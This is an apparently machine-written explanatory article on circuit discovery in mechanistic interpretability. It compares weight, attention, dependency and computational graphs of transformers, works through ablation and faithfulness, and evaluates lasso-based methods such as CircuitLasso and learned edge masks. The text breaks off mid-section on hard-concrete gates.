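# Sparse and block-structured graph estimation for finding circuits in trained neural networks

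## What is a circuit, and what graphs can be drawn from a trained network?

In mechanistic interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks compute their outputs, a circuit is a subgraph of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out one behaviour, such as closing a quotation with the right mark. The components are the graph's nodes, and the directed connections between them are its edges. A language model has far too many of both for anyone to read, so finding a circuit means starting from a graph of the whole network and removing almost all of it. Statisticians have long worked on similar problems, and researchers now apply their tools to trained networks, mainly sparse regression, penalties on the number of edges, and block models that sort nodes into groups. Researchers have to choose a graph before they can use any of these tools.

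### The parts of a transformer

Most of this work concerns transformers, the architecture behind current language models. A transformer splits text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps one running vector for each token position, the residual stream. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe it as a communication channel: it does no processing of its own, and every layer takes its input from it through a linear map and adds its output back. In GPT-2 small, the 2019 OpenAI model on which much of the circuit literature works, the vector has 768 numbers and passes through 12 layers. With $h_\ell$ for the stream after layer $\ell$,

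$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + \mathrm{Attn}_\ell(h_{\ell-1}) + \mathrm{MLP}_\ell(h'_\ell),$$

where $h'_\ell$ is the stream once the attention part has made its addition. (The formula leaves out layer normalisation, a rescaling step.)

The attention part consists of heads, 12 per layer in GPT-2 small, which move information between token positions. Each head has four matrices. Its query matrix $W_Q$ and key matrix $W_K$ turn the stream at every position into a query and a key, and the match between the query at one position and the key at another sets how much the head draws on that other position. The value matrix $W_V$ extracts the content to move, and the output matrix $W_O$ maps it back into the stream:

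$$A = \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q^\top K}{\sqrt{d_{\text{head}}}}\right), \qquad \Delta h = W_O V A^\top.$$

The softmax makes the attention weights in each row of $A$ sum to one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the choice of positions (queries and keys) is separable from the choice of content (values and outputs).

The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) then acts on each position separately. It typically has four times as many neurons as the stream has dimensions. Each neuron takes a weighted sum of the stream's values using its own input weights, passes the sum through a nonlinear function, and adds its output vector, scaled by the result, to the stream.

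Every component adds to the same vector, so each one can connect to components in all later layers. Elhage and colleagues multiply the output weights of one component by the input weights of a later one and call the product a virtual weight. The graph is therefore dense from the start. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, which form 9,504 pairs of heads in different layers, not counting neurons.

### Four graphs of one network

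A weight graph comes from the parameters alone. Inside an MLP an edge can be one entry of a weight matrix. Between two heads, which are whole matrices, it has to be a summary. Wang (2026), in *The Communication Map of a Transformer*, scores an earlier component with write matrix $W$ and a later one with read matrix $R$ by

$$C = \frac{\|RW\|_F}{\|R\|_F\,\|W\|_F},$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. The score runs from 0 to 1 and is high when the directions in which one component writes strongly are those that the other amplifies. If the directions of one component were random, the average of $C^2$ would be exactly $1/d$, with $d$ the width of the stream, so there is a chance level to compare against. An edge here means that a signal could pass. Wang describes the map as one of the channels that the weights permit, whatever traffic a given text sends through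 them.

An attention graph has token positions as nodes and the attention weights of one head on one input as edges, so each input gives a new graph. On the sequence A B C A B, an induction head (a head that continues repeated patterns) puts a heavy edge from C to the second B, because C followed B earlier. The heavy edge means that the head mixed in much of the value vector from C. It doesn't show what that vector contained, and if the vector was close to zero, the head moved almost nothing along the edge.

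To build a dependency graph, a researcher runs the network on many inputs, records the activations, and draws an edge where one unit helps predict another, for instance where a regression gives it a nonzero coefficient. The edge represents a statistical relationship between the units' activations on those inputs. If two units both follow a third and the regression leaves the third out, the two will predict each other even with no connection between them.

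The computational graph represents the operations that turn input into output. Its nodes are attention heads, MLPs or neurons, and its edges carry one node's output into another's input. The architecture fixes this graph, so it doesn't need to be estimated, but researchers still have to find which edges matter for a behaviour, usually by intervening on them. *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023) turns this into a procedure called ACDC. It works backwards from the output, replacing what flows along each edge and deleting the edge if a chosen score changes by less than a threshold. The signals on the remaining edges affected that score for the inputs and replacement values used.

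Four neurons are enough to make these graphs disagree. Neurons A and B both feed D, with weights 10 and 0.1. B also feeds C, with weight 1, and C feeds nothing. The task is to tell two kinds of prompt apart, and the network answers "yes" if D exceeds 11. On this task A always equals 1, while B is 0 on the "no" prompts and 20 on the "yes" prompts. So

$$D = 10 \cdot A + 0.1 \cdot B,$$

which is 10 for "no" and 12 for "yes".

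In the weight graph, the edge from A to D is a hundred times as heavy as the edge from B to D, but A sends the same value on every prompt. All the information that separates "yes" from "no" reaches D through B's edge, which has a weight of 0.1, so a researcher who keeps only the heaviest edge into D keeps the wrong one. A dependency graph leaves out A, because a constant predicts nothing. But C tracks B perfectly, so it predicts D as well as B does, even though no path leads from C to D. Intervention distinguishes B from both A and C. Replacing B's value with its value from a prompt of the other kind flips the answer, while doing the same to A or C does not change it.

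The weight of 10 still matters, because A may vary on other inputs and will then dominate D. A weight graph covers all inputs, whereas a circuit is a claim about one behaviour, so weight, attention and dependency graphs are best seen as sources of candidate edges that still need to be tested by intervention.

### Ablation, sufficiency, necessity and faithfulness

The intervention has a general name, ablation: replacing a component's activation with zero, with its mean, or with its value on another input. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, write the effect of ablating a set of components $S$ on an input $x$ as

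$$s_S(x) = M\big(f(x)\big) - M\big(f(x_{[S \leftarrow \tilde h_S]})\big),$$

where $M$ is a score computed from the network's output and $\tilde h_S$ is the replacement.

The replacement value can determine whether a unit looks essential. Setting A to zero in the four-neuron network changes D to 0 or 2, so the answer is always "no" and A looks essential. Replacing A with its mean on the task, which is 1, changes nothing. Counterfactual ablation, which takes the value from another prompt of the task, also leaves A's contribution unchanged. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) rejected zero ablation because zero is an arbitrary value and later components may rely on a unit's average as a constant. But the result of mean ablation depends on which inputs are averaged. If A averages 0.5 over general text, ablating with that mean lowers D to 5 or 7, and A looks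 essential again. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, average over the model's training data, while Wang and colleagues average over sentences with the same grammar as the task but unrelated names.

The standard example of a circuit in a language model comes from Wang and colleagues, who studied GPT-2 small. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They measured performance by the logit difference, which is the model's raw score for the correct name minus its raw score for the other name, and which averages 3.56 over such sentences. They found a circuit of 26 attention heads. They treated each head at each token position as a node, and the circuit contains 1.1% of these nodes. When they mean-ablated the other heads, the logit difference fell by 0.46, so the circuit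 kept 87% of the performance.

That tests sufficiency, or whether the circuit alone can reproduce the behaviour. But the paper left all the MLPs running, and it also found that the model can't do the task without the MLPs after the first layer, so the 87% is a result about the heads when the MLPs are intact.

A circuit is necessary if removing it destroys the behaviour. A circuit can easily be sufficient without being necessary, or the other way round. Wang and colleagues imagine a model with two identical circuits in parallel. If the circuits are joined by an OR, each is sufficient but not necessary. With an AND, the reverse is true. They found the OR case in their own model, where ablating all the heads that copy the correct name to the output reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because other heads took over the copying. Some papers call the necessity test completeness, including *Rethinking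 Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025), which removes the circuit and scores what is left.

Faithfulness is the degree to which a circuit works the way the full network does, beyond giving the same answers. Many papers use the word more narrowly. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) counts a circuit as faithful if task performance holds when every edge outside the circuit is corrupted, which is sufficiency. *Sheaf Discovery with Joint Computation Graph Pruning and Flexible Granularity* (2024) distinguishes this kind of task performance from agreement with the model's whole output distribution. Barez and colleagues note that others require both sufficiency and necessity.

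A good score on the task is weak evidence that a circuit is faithful. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) shows this in a model that picks up labels from examples in its prompt. When the labels are symbols, the intact model prefers the right answer by a margin of 0.55, while a set of 189 heads, with the others resampled, reaches 0.89. The heads outside the set must have been lowering the margin in the intact model, so the circuit does the task but leaves out part of what the model does. A circuit can also get the right answers through a computation that the intact network doesn't use.

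### Why look for a sparse graph?

One reason is the number of possible circuits. *Circuit Compositions* (2024) writes a circuit as a mask, a string of $N$ zeros and ones that switches each of $N$ nodes off or on, so there are $2^N$ candidates. For the 144 heads of GPT-2 small, that is about $2 \times 10^{43}$. If the mask covers the 9,504 head-to-head edges instead, the number has more than 2,800 digits. We need a criterion for choosing among the subgraphs that fit, because these include the entire network, which is perfectly faithful but explains nothing. Preferring small circuits provides a criterion, but the search is still hard because there are about $3 \times 10^{28}$ ways to pick exactly 26 of the 144 heads.

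For the same reason, "minimal" can mean several things, and *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes four grades. A circuit meets the weakest if it contains at least one component whose removal breaks it, and the strongest if no smaller faithful circuit exists anywhere in the network. A method that deletes edges one at a time is not guaranteed to reach the strongest grade, because an early deletion may rule out a smaller faithful circuit.

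A circuit also has to be small enough for people to read. Gao and colleagues show one with 12 nodes and 9 edges, and a patient reader can check each of them but could not do the same for 189 heads.

The deeper motive for seeking sparse structure is superposition, the representation of more features than there are dimensions, so that features share neurons and directions. A feature is a pattern in the activations, often a direction, that stands for one concept. If networks do this, a dense network may be a compressed version of a much larger sparse one, and a search for sparse structure would be looking for something real. An edge between two shared neurons in a weight graph would also serve several features at once. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition is still a hypothesis for large language models, because the neurons it predicts, which respond to several unrelated concepts,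 can also arise when there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own.

Sparsity is partly a convenience and partly an assumption that doesn't always hold. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* expanded its set from 79 heads to 189 because the 79 kept only about 60% of the margin. Barez and colleagues say that a circuit is rarely sparse, necessary and sufficient at once.

Methods usually express a preference for sparsity as a penalty. The L0 penalty is proportional to the number of nonzero entries, and the L1 penalty to the sum of their absolute values. For the two weights (3, 0.4), the L0 count is 2 and the L1 sum is 3.4. Suppose these values fit the data best, and moving a weight from its best value $a$ to $w$ raises the loss by $\tfrac12 (w-a)^2$. With an L0 penalty of 0.5 per nonzero weight, deleting either weight lowers the penalty by 0.5. Deleting the small one raises the loss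 by only 0.08, but deleting the large one would raise it by 4.5, so the result is (3, 0). With a penalty of 0.5 times the L1 sum, each weight moves towards zero by 0.5, or becomes zero if it is closer than that, which gives (2.5, 0). Both penalties remove the small weight, but L1 also shrinks the large one.

Researchers accept L1's shrinkage because L0's derivative is zero almost everywhere, so an optimiser has no gradient to follow. L1's gradient stays the same size however small the weight becomes. But L1 depends on how weights and activations are scaled. Halving a weight and doubling the activation it multiplies lowers the penalty without changing what the network computes. Neither penalty measures performance on the task, so without a term for correct answers, both would delete the four-neuron network's 0.1 weight first.

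Nodes can also be features learned by a sparse autoencoder (SAE), an auxiliary network that encodes an activation vector $h$ as a much longer vector $z$, most of whose entries are zero, and then reconstructs $h$ from $z$. Training minimises $\|h - D(z)\|_2^2 + \lambda \|z\|_1$, where $D$ is the decoder and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the L1 penalty. Each entry of $z$ is a candidate feature and can serve as a node. A transcoder has the same form but takes the input of an MLP and predicts the MLP's output, so its features approximate the MLP's computation as well as describing activations. People can often name such features even when they can't name individual neurons. However, the graph then describes an approximation of the network and must account for the reconstruction error.

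### Three tasks that look alike

Papers about sparse circuits do one of three things, and a result about one doesn't carry over to the others without further work.

Estimating a sparse graph leaves the network unchanged. ACDC does this, and Wang and colleagues did it by hand. Learning a mask by gradient descent also belongs here, because it trains only the mask's gates and keeps the network's weights fixed. The resulting graph is a claim about the original network, but the method may have picked the wrong edges.

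Gao and colleagues train transformers from scratch under an L0 constraint, then look for circuits with a learned mask. In the sparsest models, about one weight in a thousand is nonzero. Because retraining produces a different network, their findings apply to these sparse models and not necessarily to an existing dense one. To study a dense model, they need "bridges", maps that translate between the activations of the two networks, and they call their results with bridges preliminary.

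Replacement swaps some of the original network's parts for sparse approximations and traces circuits through the result. How much one learns about the original depends on how well the substitute imitates it. Cross-layer transcoders, for example, have features that can write to their own layer and all later ones. The survey by Barez and colleagues reports that when these transcoders replaced every MLP in an 18-layer model, the most likely next token matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The match on a single prompt can be exact, but only if the researcher freezes the attention patterns and normalisation factors from the original run and adds a correction for the error at each layer. Even a circuit that accurately describes the substitute can be wrong about the original network.

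## Can sparse regression recover a circuit from recorded activations?

Building a dependency graph takes little computation because it can be estimated from stored activations, whereas ACDC runs the network again for every edge it tests. Statisticians have had suitable methods for about twenty years and have used them on proteins, genes and brain recordings. These methods will find circuits in a trained network only if the units that help to predict another unit are mostly the units that feed into it.

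### A regression for every unit

Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006), in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso*, proposed a method called neighbourhood selection. Suppose we have recorded $p$ units on $n$ inputs. For each unit $a$ in turn, the method predicts its activations $X_a$ from those of all the other units with a lasso, a linear regression that puts an L1 penalty on its coefficients:

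$$\hat\theta^{a} = \arg\min_{\theta:\,\theta_a=0}\ \frac{1}{n}\,\|X_a - X\theta\|_2^2 + \lambda\|\theta\|_1 .$$

The penalty makes most coefficients exactly zero, and the units with nonzero coefficients become the neighbours of $a$. Unit $b$ can be a neighbour of $a$ when $a$ is not a neighbour of $b$, so the researcher has to decide whether one nonzero coefficient is enough for an edge.

Let $K = \Sigma^{-1}$ be the precision matrix, the inverse of the activations' covariance matrix. When unit $a$ is regressed on all the other units without a penalty, the best coefficient on $b$ is $-K_{ab}/K_{aa}$. If the activations are jointly Gaussian, this coefficient is zero exactly when $a$ and $b$ are independent given all the other units. This is why regression can do better than a table of correlations. If A feeds B and B feeds C, A and C are correlated, but A adds nothing to the prediction of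 C once B is among the predictors. Activations are not Gaussian, however, so a zero means only that $b$ doesn't improve a linear prediction of $a$ from the other units.

The graphical lasso estimates the whole precision matrix at once. Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2007), in *Sparse inverse covariance estimation with the lasso*, maximise

$$\log\det\Theta - \mathrm{tr}(S\Theta) - \rho\,\|\Theta\|_1 ,$$

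where $S$ is the covariance matrix of the data and $\Theta$ the estimate of $K$. The first two terms are the Gaussian log-likelihood. Their algorithm cycles through the variables and fits a modified lasso to each, so neighbourhood selection is an approximation to it. In 2007 it solved a problem with 1,000 variables in about a minute.

Both methods give undirected graphs, which are poorly suited to neural networks. Suppose A and B are independent units that both feed D. Knowing D and A gives some information about B, so A and B are dependent given D, and the precision matrix has a nonzero entry for them even though they are not connected. A researcher who knows the layer order can solve this by regressing each unit only on earlier ones, so that D is never a predictor of A. *Penalized Likelihood Methods for Estimation of Sparse High Dimensional Directed Acyclic Graphs* (2009) developed lasso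 estimates for data with a known order, motivated by gene regulation and time series.

### When the lasso finds the right edges

Meinshausen and Bühlmann prove that neighbourhood selection finds the true graph as the data grow, under several assumptions. The samples must be independent, each unit must have few neighbours, and no unit may be almost an exact linear function of the others. The penalty must also be larger than the one that predicts best. In their example, all variables are independent except for one correlated pair, and with the best-predicting penalty the probability of choosing a wrong neighbourhood tends to 1 because the regression includes noise variables. In a test by Friedman and colleagues on 11 proteins measured in 7,466 cells, cross-validation error was lowest with no penalty, which leaves practically every edge in the graph.

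Even with the right penalty, the lasso can choose a false parent over true ones. Zhao and Yu (2006), in *On Model Selection Consistency of Lasso*, found the condition that rules this out, which they call the irrepresentable condition. Let $C_{11}$ be the covariance matrix of the true parents, $C_{21}$ the covariances between the false candidates and the true parents, and $\beta_{(1)}$ the true coefficients. The condition is

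$$\big|\,C_{21}\,C_{11}^{-1}\,\mathrm{sign}(\beta_{(1)})\,\big| < 1$$

for every false candidate. Zhao and Yu prove that it is almost necessary and sufficient: when it fails, no amount of data and no choice of penalty makes the lasso reliable.

For example, suppose a unit $y$ has two true parents, $x_1$ and $x_2$, which are uncorrelated and each have variance 1 and a coefficient of 1. A third unit $x_3$, also with variance 1, doesn't feed into $y$ but has a correlation of 0.6 with each parent, perhaps because it takes input from both. $C_{11}$ is then the identity matrix, so the left side is $0.6 + 0.6 = 1.2$, which is above the limit.

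One unit of $x_3$ can replace roughly 0.6 units of $x_1$ plus 0.6 units of $x_2$, which adds 1 to the L1 sum and removes 1.2. Swapping a small amount $\epsilon$ therefore lowers the penalty in proportion to $\epsilon$, while the loss of fit is proportional to $\epsilon^2$, so some swapping always lowers the objective. With unlimited data, the solution can be worked out by hand. As $\lambda$ decreases from a high value, $x_3$ enters the model first, at $\lambda = 2.4$, and is the only variable in it until $\lambda$ reaches 1.4. At $\lambda = 0.2$, the coefficients of $x_1$, $x_2$ and $x_3$ are 0.86, 0.86 and 0.07. The false parent, $x_3$, drops out only when $\lambda = 0$, but with finite, noisy data, regression without a penalty does not give a sparse solution.

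The signs of the coefficients also matter. If $x_2$ had a coefficient of $-1$, the sum would be $0.6 - 0.6 = 0$ and the lasso would drop $x_3$. With more parents, weaker correlations can make the lasso select a false parent. For a unit with nine uncorrelated parents, all with positive coefficients, a correlation of only 0.12 with each parent is enough, since $9 \times 0.12 = 1.08$. Units in a transformer can have hundreds of inputs. Layer order doesn't prevent this error, because $x_3$ may well be in a layer between the true parents and $y$.

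The failure is often partial. According to *Lasso-type recovery of sparse representations for high-dimensional data* (2008), under weaker conditions the lasso still keeps the true variables but adds a moderate number of false ones. So even if a lasso graph describes the circuit poorly, it may still be a reasonable list of candidate edges.

Hidden common causes are harder to live with, because no regression can adjust for a unit that nobody recorded. If $O$ stands for the recorded units and $H$ for the hidden ones, the precision matrix of the recorded units is

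$$K_{OO} - K_{OH}K_{HH}^{-1}K_{HO},$$

and the second term can put a nonzero entry between any two units that share a hidden neighbour. When the hidden units are few, this term has low rank, and the latent-variable graphical lasso, which *Robust Network Topology Inference and Processing of Graph Signals* (2023) describes, changes the likelihood to allow for them. *Robust Latent Variable Graphical Models* (2026) gives conditions under which such a method recovers the graph exactly. They include an irrepresentability condition, which reduces to the ordinary graphical lasso's when nothing is hidden.

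Very few researchers seem to have fitted such models to a trained network. A limited search of preprints found no graphical-lasso or partial-correlation studies of a trained network's units. Some papers have similar titles but do something else. *Learning to Discover Sparse Graphical Models* (Belilovsky, Kastner and colleagues, 2017) trains a network to estimate graphs from covariance matrices, and *Joint Precision Neural Networks* (Cavallo, Rey and colleagues, 2026) builds the precision matrix of the input data into a network's architecture.

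The closest case comes from biology. *Thresholded Graphical Lasso Adjusts for Latent Variables* (2021) applied the graphical lasso to recordings of neurons responding to moving gratings. The resulting graph was very dense, which the paper attributes to the many unrecorded neurons. Removing the weakest edges made the graph sparse, and the remaining edges more often joined neurons with the same preferred angle. The paper presents this as validation, but two neurons with a shared hidden input would also prefer the same angle. Artificial networks are easier in this respect because a researcher can record every unit.

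### CircuitLasso

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, apply the regression approach to language models under the name CircuitLasso. They write the activations as a linear structural equation model, a set of equations in which each variable is a weighted sum of its parents plus a remainder:

$$X = A^\top X + \varepsilon .$$

The matrix $X$ of recorded activations has a row for each unit and a column for each observation. A nonzero $A_{ij}$ represents an edge from unit $i$ to unit $j$. The estimate of $A$ minimises $\|X - A^\top X\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1$ over matrices whose graph has no cycles.

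Searching over graphs without cycles is normally the part of such a problem that takes the most computation. Yin and colleagues avoid this search by sorting the units in the order in which the network computes them, with attention before the MLP within each layer, and fixing at zero every block of $A$ that would run from later units to earlier ones. This makes $A$ block upper-triangular and splits the problem into separate lasso regressions, one for each location in the network. Each has a single best value that a standard algorithm can find.

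In the first version of the method, the units are the individual numbers in the outputs of attention and MLP modules. The data come from the pairs of clean and corrupted prompts that intervention methods use, pooled into one set, and each activation is averaged over the tokens of its prompt. The network runs forward once per prompt, with no backward pass. The compute needed for the regressions grows with the square of the number of locations, so the method is most efficient when the researcher examines few locations and the prompts are long.

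The second version uses SAE features. For a location $i$ and a later location $j$, with feature activations $Z_i$ and $Z_j$, it solves

$$\hat A_{ij} = \arg\min_{A}\ \|Z_j - A^\top Z_i\|_F^2 + \lambda\|A\|_1 .$$

Another lasso predicts a target label from the features at a chosen layer. The computation saved by using lasso matters most between neighbouring layers. With 32,768 features per layer, there are about a billion possible edges between two such layers, far too many to test one at a time.

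### Results on circuits known in advance

*InterpBench* (2024) is a set of 86 small transformers with built-in circuits. Of these, 85 were trained to implement circuits from Tracr, a compiler that turns short programs into transformer weights. The last model does a simplified version of the Mary-and-John task, using the circuit that Wang and colleagues proposed for GPT-2 small. The circuits' nodes are attention heads and MLPs.

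Yin and colleagues compared CircuitLasso with EAP and EAP-IG on the 16 main synthetic models and the Mary-and-John model. EAP and EAP-IG use gradients to approximate the effect of intervening on each edge. The score is the structural Hamming distance, the number of missed edges plus the number of spurious ones.

| Method | Mean distance, 17 tasks | Mean runtime | Missed edges per synthetic task | Spurious edges per synthetic task |
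|---|---|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 s | 1.90 | 0.44 |
| EAP-IG | 2.98 | 49.1 s | 1.65 | 0.54 |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 s | 2.23 | 0.85 |

CircuitLasso scored exactly the same as EAP-IG on 11 of the 16 synthetic tasks and took a third of the time. A version with nonlinear regressions reduced the mean distance to 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one. The paper claims comparable accuracy, not statistical equivalence, and the results support that claim.

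These results are limited evidence about finding circuits, however, because the true circuits are tiny. They average 3.3 edges, and nine of the 16 have only two. A method that returned no edges would score 3.31 on the synthetic tasks, where CircuitLasso scores about 2.35 and EAP-IG about 2.19. Missed edges make up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors. Averaged over tasks, it finds 40% of the true edges, compared with 49% for EAP-IG. On the two-edge circuits, CircuitLasso found one edge in seven cases and neither in the other two.

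CircuitLasso's spurious edges all come from two tasks. On one of these, which has eight true edges, both CircuitLasso and EAP-IG missed six and added five false ones. That is 11 errors, compared with eight for returning no edges at all. The CircuitLasso paper argues that a spurious edge usually does more harm than a missed one. This is reasonable for someone who wants a few reliable edges to investigate, but a circuit that lacks more than half its edges is unlikely to be sufficient for the behaviour.

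The Mary-and-John model is the only one of the 17 whose circuit researchers first proposed for a real language model. For this model, the averages imply distances of about 16 for CircuitLasso, 15.7 for EAP-IG and 12 for EAP, which changes the ranking and puts plain EAP first. A single model is weak evidence, but this one is the closest to the intended use.

### Features in GPT-2 small

No true circuit is available for the second version of the method, so Yin and colleagues present it as a case study. They ran GPT-2 small on 8,551 sentences from CoLA, a collection of example sentences from linguistics publications, labeled for grammaticality. They fitted the regressions between consecutive layers, picked the last-layer features with the largest coefficients for the label, and traced each one back through its strongest parents.

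Some of the resulting paths are easy to read. For example, a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12 leads back to similar features in layers 11, 10, 9 and 8. The residual stream would also produce this pattern, called persistence in the paper, without any computation, because it carries an earlier layer's output forward. An edge between two such features may therefore only mean that the signal passed between them unchanged.

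The paper acknowledges that other edges are wrong. For example, the "-self" feature in layer 12 has a parent in layer 11 that represents hunger and thirst. The paper calls this edge spurious and attributes it to sentences where the two ideas occur together. We would expect this kind of error when two features share a cause in the data.

They also report an edge from a feature for eating food in layer 8 to a feature for hunger in layer 9, which they call anti-causal because people get hungry before they eat. I would not count this edge as an error yet, because the causal order of hunger and eating in the world is not evidence of the order in which a network computes the two features. A model that has just read about food may well compute something about hunger next. For the same reason, the edge from hunger in layer 9 to eating in layer 10, which they present as a success, is no better supported.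 Only an intervention on the earlier feature could settle either case.

The regression on the label predicts grammaticality, which linguists assigned to the sentences and GPT-2 small does not output. The regression is therefore a probe. It finds features that a classifier could use to predict grammaticality, whether or not the model uses them. It is also not a very good probe. The penalty was chosen to maximize accuracy on test sentences, which reached 72.8%, but a penalty strong enough to remove nearly all the weight still gave 69.1%. Meinshausen and Bühlmann also warn against using the penalty that predicts best. At that setting, about 14% of the coefficients, or some 4,600 features, were larger than 0.41 in absolute value, and the largest was 12.3.

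The paper tests its features by ablating them in the original model, and their faithfulness and completeness scores are close to those of SHIFT, an intervention-based method. Its test of the edges is much weaker. The test sets coefficients to zero in the fitted regression and measures how the regression's output changes, without using GPT-2 small, so it shows only which edges matter to the regression.

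Sparse regression does better at the more modest job of ranking features within a single layer. In a second experiment, a classifier predicted people's professions from short biographies, after training on data in which profession was correlated with gender. The layer's SAE features were ranked by their lasso coefficients, and those that tracked gender were picked out by hand and set to zero. On Pythia-70M, a small open model, the classifier then reached 90.5% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 88.5% using SHIFT, and the run took 37 seconds, compared with 258. On Gemma-2-9B, Google's nine-billion-parameter model, the run took 107 seconds, compared with 908 for SHIFT. The paper calls this a demonstration of usefulness, not of circuit learning, because it involves one layer and no edges between features.

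### What activations do to the assumptions

The same prompt always gives the same activations, so the remainder $\varepsilon$ in the structural equations is the part of the network's computation that a linear function fails to capture, rather than noise. This remainder depends on the parents, which violates an assumption of Zhao and Yu's theory. Yin and colleagues answer that a real dependency will generically leave a nonzero linear coefficient. That is true of most functions, but the exceptions matter in a neural network. If two units independently take the values 1 and −1 with equal probability and a third computes their product, the third has zero correlation with each of them. A linear regression on the two units then finds no parents, however many prompts are recorded.

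The samples are also not fully independent, because tokens in the same prompt depend on each other. Averaging over each prompt's tokens avoids this by leaving one observation per prompt. But a clean prompt and its corrupted version share most of their words, so pooling them gives fewer independent observations than there are prompts. Averaging also discards position, which matters because the nodes of the Mary-and-John circuit are heads at particular positions.

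The residual stream creates a different problem because layers only add to it. If a researcher records the stream before and after a layer, along with the layer's output, the stream after the layer is exactly the sum of the other two, so the covariance matrix has no inverse. Meinshausen and Bühlmann point out that the edges are then not uniquely defined. The lasso also has trouble telling imperfect copies apart, because when two earlier units carry the same signal, any split of the coefficient between them gives the same penalty.

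In *On the inconsistency of ℓ1-penalised sparse precision matrix estimation*, Heinävaara, Leppä-aho and colleagues (2016) show how badly the graphical lasso can perform when variables are near-copies. They simulated ten outputs as linear functions of two inputs plus a little noise, $y = Ax + \epsilon$, with 50 random choices of $A$. When the noise had a standard deviation of 0.1 or less, the graphical lasso did little better than random guessing with either 100 or 1,000 samples, even though they gave every tunable method the true number of edges. Inverting the covariance matrix and keeping the largest entries worked much better.

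The L1 penalty causes this failure. The true entries of the precision matrix grow as one over the noise variance, so as the noise shrinks, the penalty on the correct matrix grows at the same rate, while the likelihood gain grows only logarithmically. More data cannot help. Transformer activations have no noise in this sense, which is the worst case for the graphical lasso. CircuitLasso avoids this problem because it regresses later units on earlier ones and doesn't estimate those large entries. It can still fail when some of the earlier units are near-copies of each other.

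The full residual stream after layer 8, at all token positions, determines everything that later layers compute, so recording it would leave no hidden parents. The SAE version records features instead, and these omit part of the stream. The next layer's input still includes the part that the SAE failed to reconstruct, so this reconstruction error is a hidden parent of the next layer's features. Because the error depends on the same activations as the recorded features, the regression can attribute the error's effect to a feature. A regression between non-adjacent layers also leaves out the layers in between, so it cannot separate direct edges from indirect ones.

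Yin and colleagues concede most of this. They write that linearity, independent noise and the absence of hidden causes hold only approximately in a transformer, and they don't rely on theorems that require these assumptions. They claim that CircuitLasso estimates a "dependency skeleton", a sparse summary of which units predict which others, and they caution against reading its edge weights as causal effects. They add that the skeleton is conservative because the L1 penalty filters out weak dependencies, whether these come from missing parents or from small real effects.

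The paper is right to back away from claiming causal effects, but the last step of its argument doesn't follow. A hidden parent can produce a strong dependency as easily as a weak one, and in the example with $x_3$ the false edge enters before both true ones. The small number of spurious edges on InterpBench does support the word "conservative", at least for small models built around known circuits. The paper also defines the skeleton as "which components influence which others", but that is a causal claim, which regression on recorded activations can't establish.

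CircuitLasso can reasonably offer a fast shortlist, but the quality of that shortlist is hard to judge without a comparison to learned masks. The CircuitLasso paper acknowledges that masks optimise faithfulness directly and so offer guarantees that its method does not, and it leaves the comparison to future work.

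## How do penalties on edges, nodes and groups cut a network down to a circuit?

CircuitLasso fits its edges without checking them against the network's output. Researchers who learn a mask do check them, at every step. They run the network with some edges partly cut, measure how much the output changes, and adjust the cuts while keeping the network's weights fixed.

### One gate per edge

Each edge from component $j$ to component $i$ gets a gate $z_{ji}$ between 0 and 1. At 1 the gate passes the edge's normal signal. At 0 it passes the signal from a corrupted prompt, a small variation on the original that calls for a different answer. In between, the edge carries a blend,

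$$z_{ji}\,y_j + (1-z_{ji})\,\tilde y_j ,$$

where $y_j$ is the output of component $j$ on the original prompt and $\tilde y_j$ its output on the corrupted one. Gradient descent then adjusts the gates to minimise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[D(p_{\text{model}}\,\|\,p_{\text{circuit}})\big] + \lambda \sum_{j,i} P(z_{ji}\neq 0).$$

$D$ is usually the KL divergence, which measures how far the circuit's next-token probabilities are from the full model's. Some researchers add a loss for wrong answers. The second term penalizes open gates, so an edge tends to stay only if cutting it would raise the first term by more than $\lambda$. After training, the researcher rounds every gate to 0 or 1.

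The four-neuron network shows why a penalized mask can succeed where a weight graph fails. There $D = 10A + 0.1B$, and the network answers "yes" when $D$ is above 11. When a "no" prompt is used as the corruption for a "yes" prompt, A equals 1 on both, so its gate has no effect on the output and the penalty closes it. B is 20 on the "yes" prompt and 0 on the "no" prompt, which gives $D = 10 + 2z_B$, so the answer stays "yes" only while B's gate $z_B$ is above 0.5. The mask therefore keeps the edge with a weight of 0.1 and drops the one with a weight of 10. However, a gate at 0.6 would also be enough for a "yes". A circuit must either include an edge or leave it out, so the gate has to be rounded, which may change what the circuit does.

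### The hard-concrete gate

A count of open gates has no useful gradient, for the same reason that the L0 penalty has none. Louizos, Welling and Kingma (2017), in *Learning Sparse Neural Networks through L_0 Regularization*, avoided this problem by making each gate random and penalising the probability that it is open. They trained weights and gates together to make networks smaller and faster. Circuit researchers adopted the same gates but kept the weights frozen.

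Each gate has one learned number, $\log\alpha$. On every training step the computer draws a random $u$ between 0 and 1 and calculates

$$s = \sigma\!\left(\frac{\log u - \log(1-u) + \log\alpha}{\beta}\right),\qquad \bar s = s(\zeta-\gamma)+\gamma,\qquad z = \min(1,\max(0,\bar s)).$$

In the first step, the sigmoid function $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and the temperature $\beta$ controls how strongly the values cluster near 0 and 1. The second step stretches the range to run from $\gamma$, which is below 0, to $\zeta$, which is above 1. The third sets values below 0 to 0 and values above 1 to 1. This clipping gives the gate a nonzero probability of being exactly 0 or exactly 1, while the values in between still have a slope that gradient descent can follow.

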